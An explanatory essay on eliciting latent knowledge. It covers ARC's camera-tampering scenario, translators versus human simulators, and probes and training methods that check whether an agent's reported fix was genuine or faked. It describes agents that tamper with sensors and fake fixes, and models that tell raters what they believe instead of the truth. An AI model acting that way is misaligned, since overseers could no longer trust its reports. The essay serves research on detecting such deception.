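Inspection takes a lot of work because a person has to find out what the agent did, but the agent may already have that information. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to extract it. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the predicted footage looks fine even though the model has the information that the cameras are no longer reliable. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

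If the agent truthfully answered the question "Was the fix genuine?", its answers would serve the same purpose as inspecting every run. The single observation "done" would split into two, each with all its weight on one trajectory, so the ratings would determine both values.

The answer wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose a detector that reads the model's internal activations labels 80% of genuine fixes and 20% of faked ones as genuine. A rater who knows these rates and starts out 90% sure that a fix is genuine will be 97.3% sure after a favourable result and 69.2% sure after an unfavourable one. To the rater, the two results look worth about 9.19 and 0.77. These values are enough to recover the true difference of 30, as the values for "done" and "should be fixed" were. A model that answers "yes" every time adds no information, because its answer is just another report chosen by the agent.

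Honesty is hard to train because two kinds of model can give the same answers during training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the 2021 report's distinction between a direct translator, which reports what the model internally represents, and a human simulator, which reports what a human judge would conclude from the available evidence. If the training questions are about runs that people have inspected thoroughly, the judge knows the truth, so both kinds of model answer correctly. They differ when asked about an uninspected fake, which the translator would call faked and the simulator would call probably genuine.

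As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, training on answers without mistakes does not favor a model that tells the truth over a human simulator, which tells people what they believe. If the answers contain mistakes, training favors the simulator because it fits them better. A human simulator would still be useful for belief-aware learning, which needs a prediction of what the rater believes, but it would be dangerous to mistake its answers for the truth.

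Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved in 2024, and no method has since removed the basic ambiguity, although researchers have made progress on extracting hidden information. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which linear probes recovered correct answers from a model's activations when its output was wrong. It then trains a second, honest persona inside the model, with access to the model's internal states. *MechELK* (2026) looks for internal features that carry knowledge, tests whether they affect the model's behaviour and then draws the knowledge out without retraining. It identified such knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. To use these findings as evidence for raters, a developer would also need to know how often the method reports knowledge the model doesn't have.

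*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a model on examples with oversight of varying quality, and tells it how good the oversight was for each one. In use, the developer asks for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would approve of. This relies on the model generalising beyond the best evaluator in training. It might generalise towards the truth, or towards what a slightly better-informed person would believe.

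Developers can use inspection to test any of these methods on facts that people can check. A developer could inspect a random sample of runs, compare the model's answers with the findings, and use the measured error rates to interpret its other answers. The developer would have to remeasure the rates as training changes the agent, and the rates would not apply to questions that no inspector can settle.
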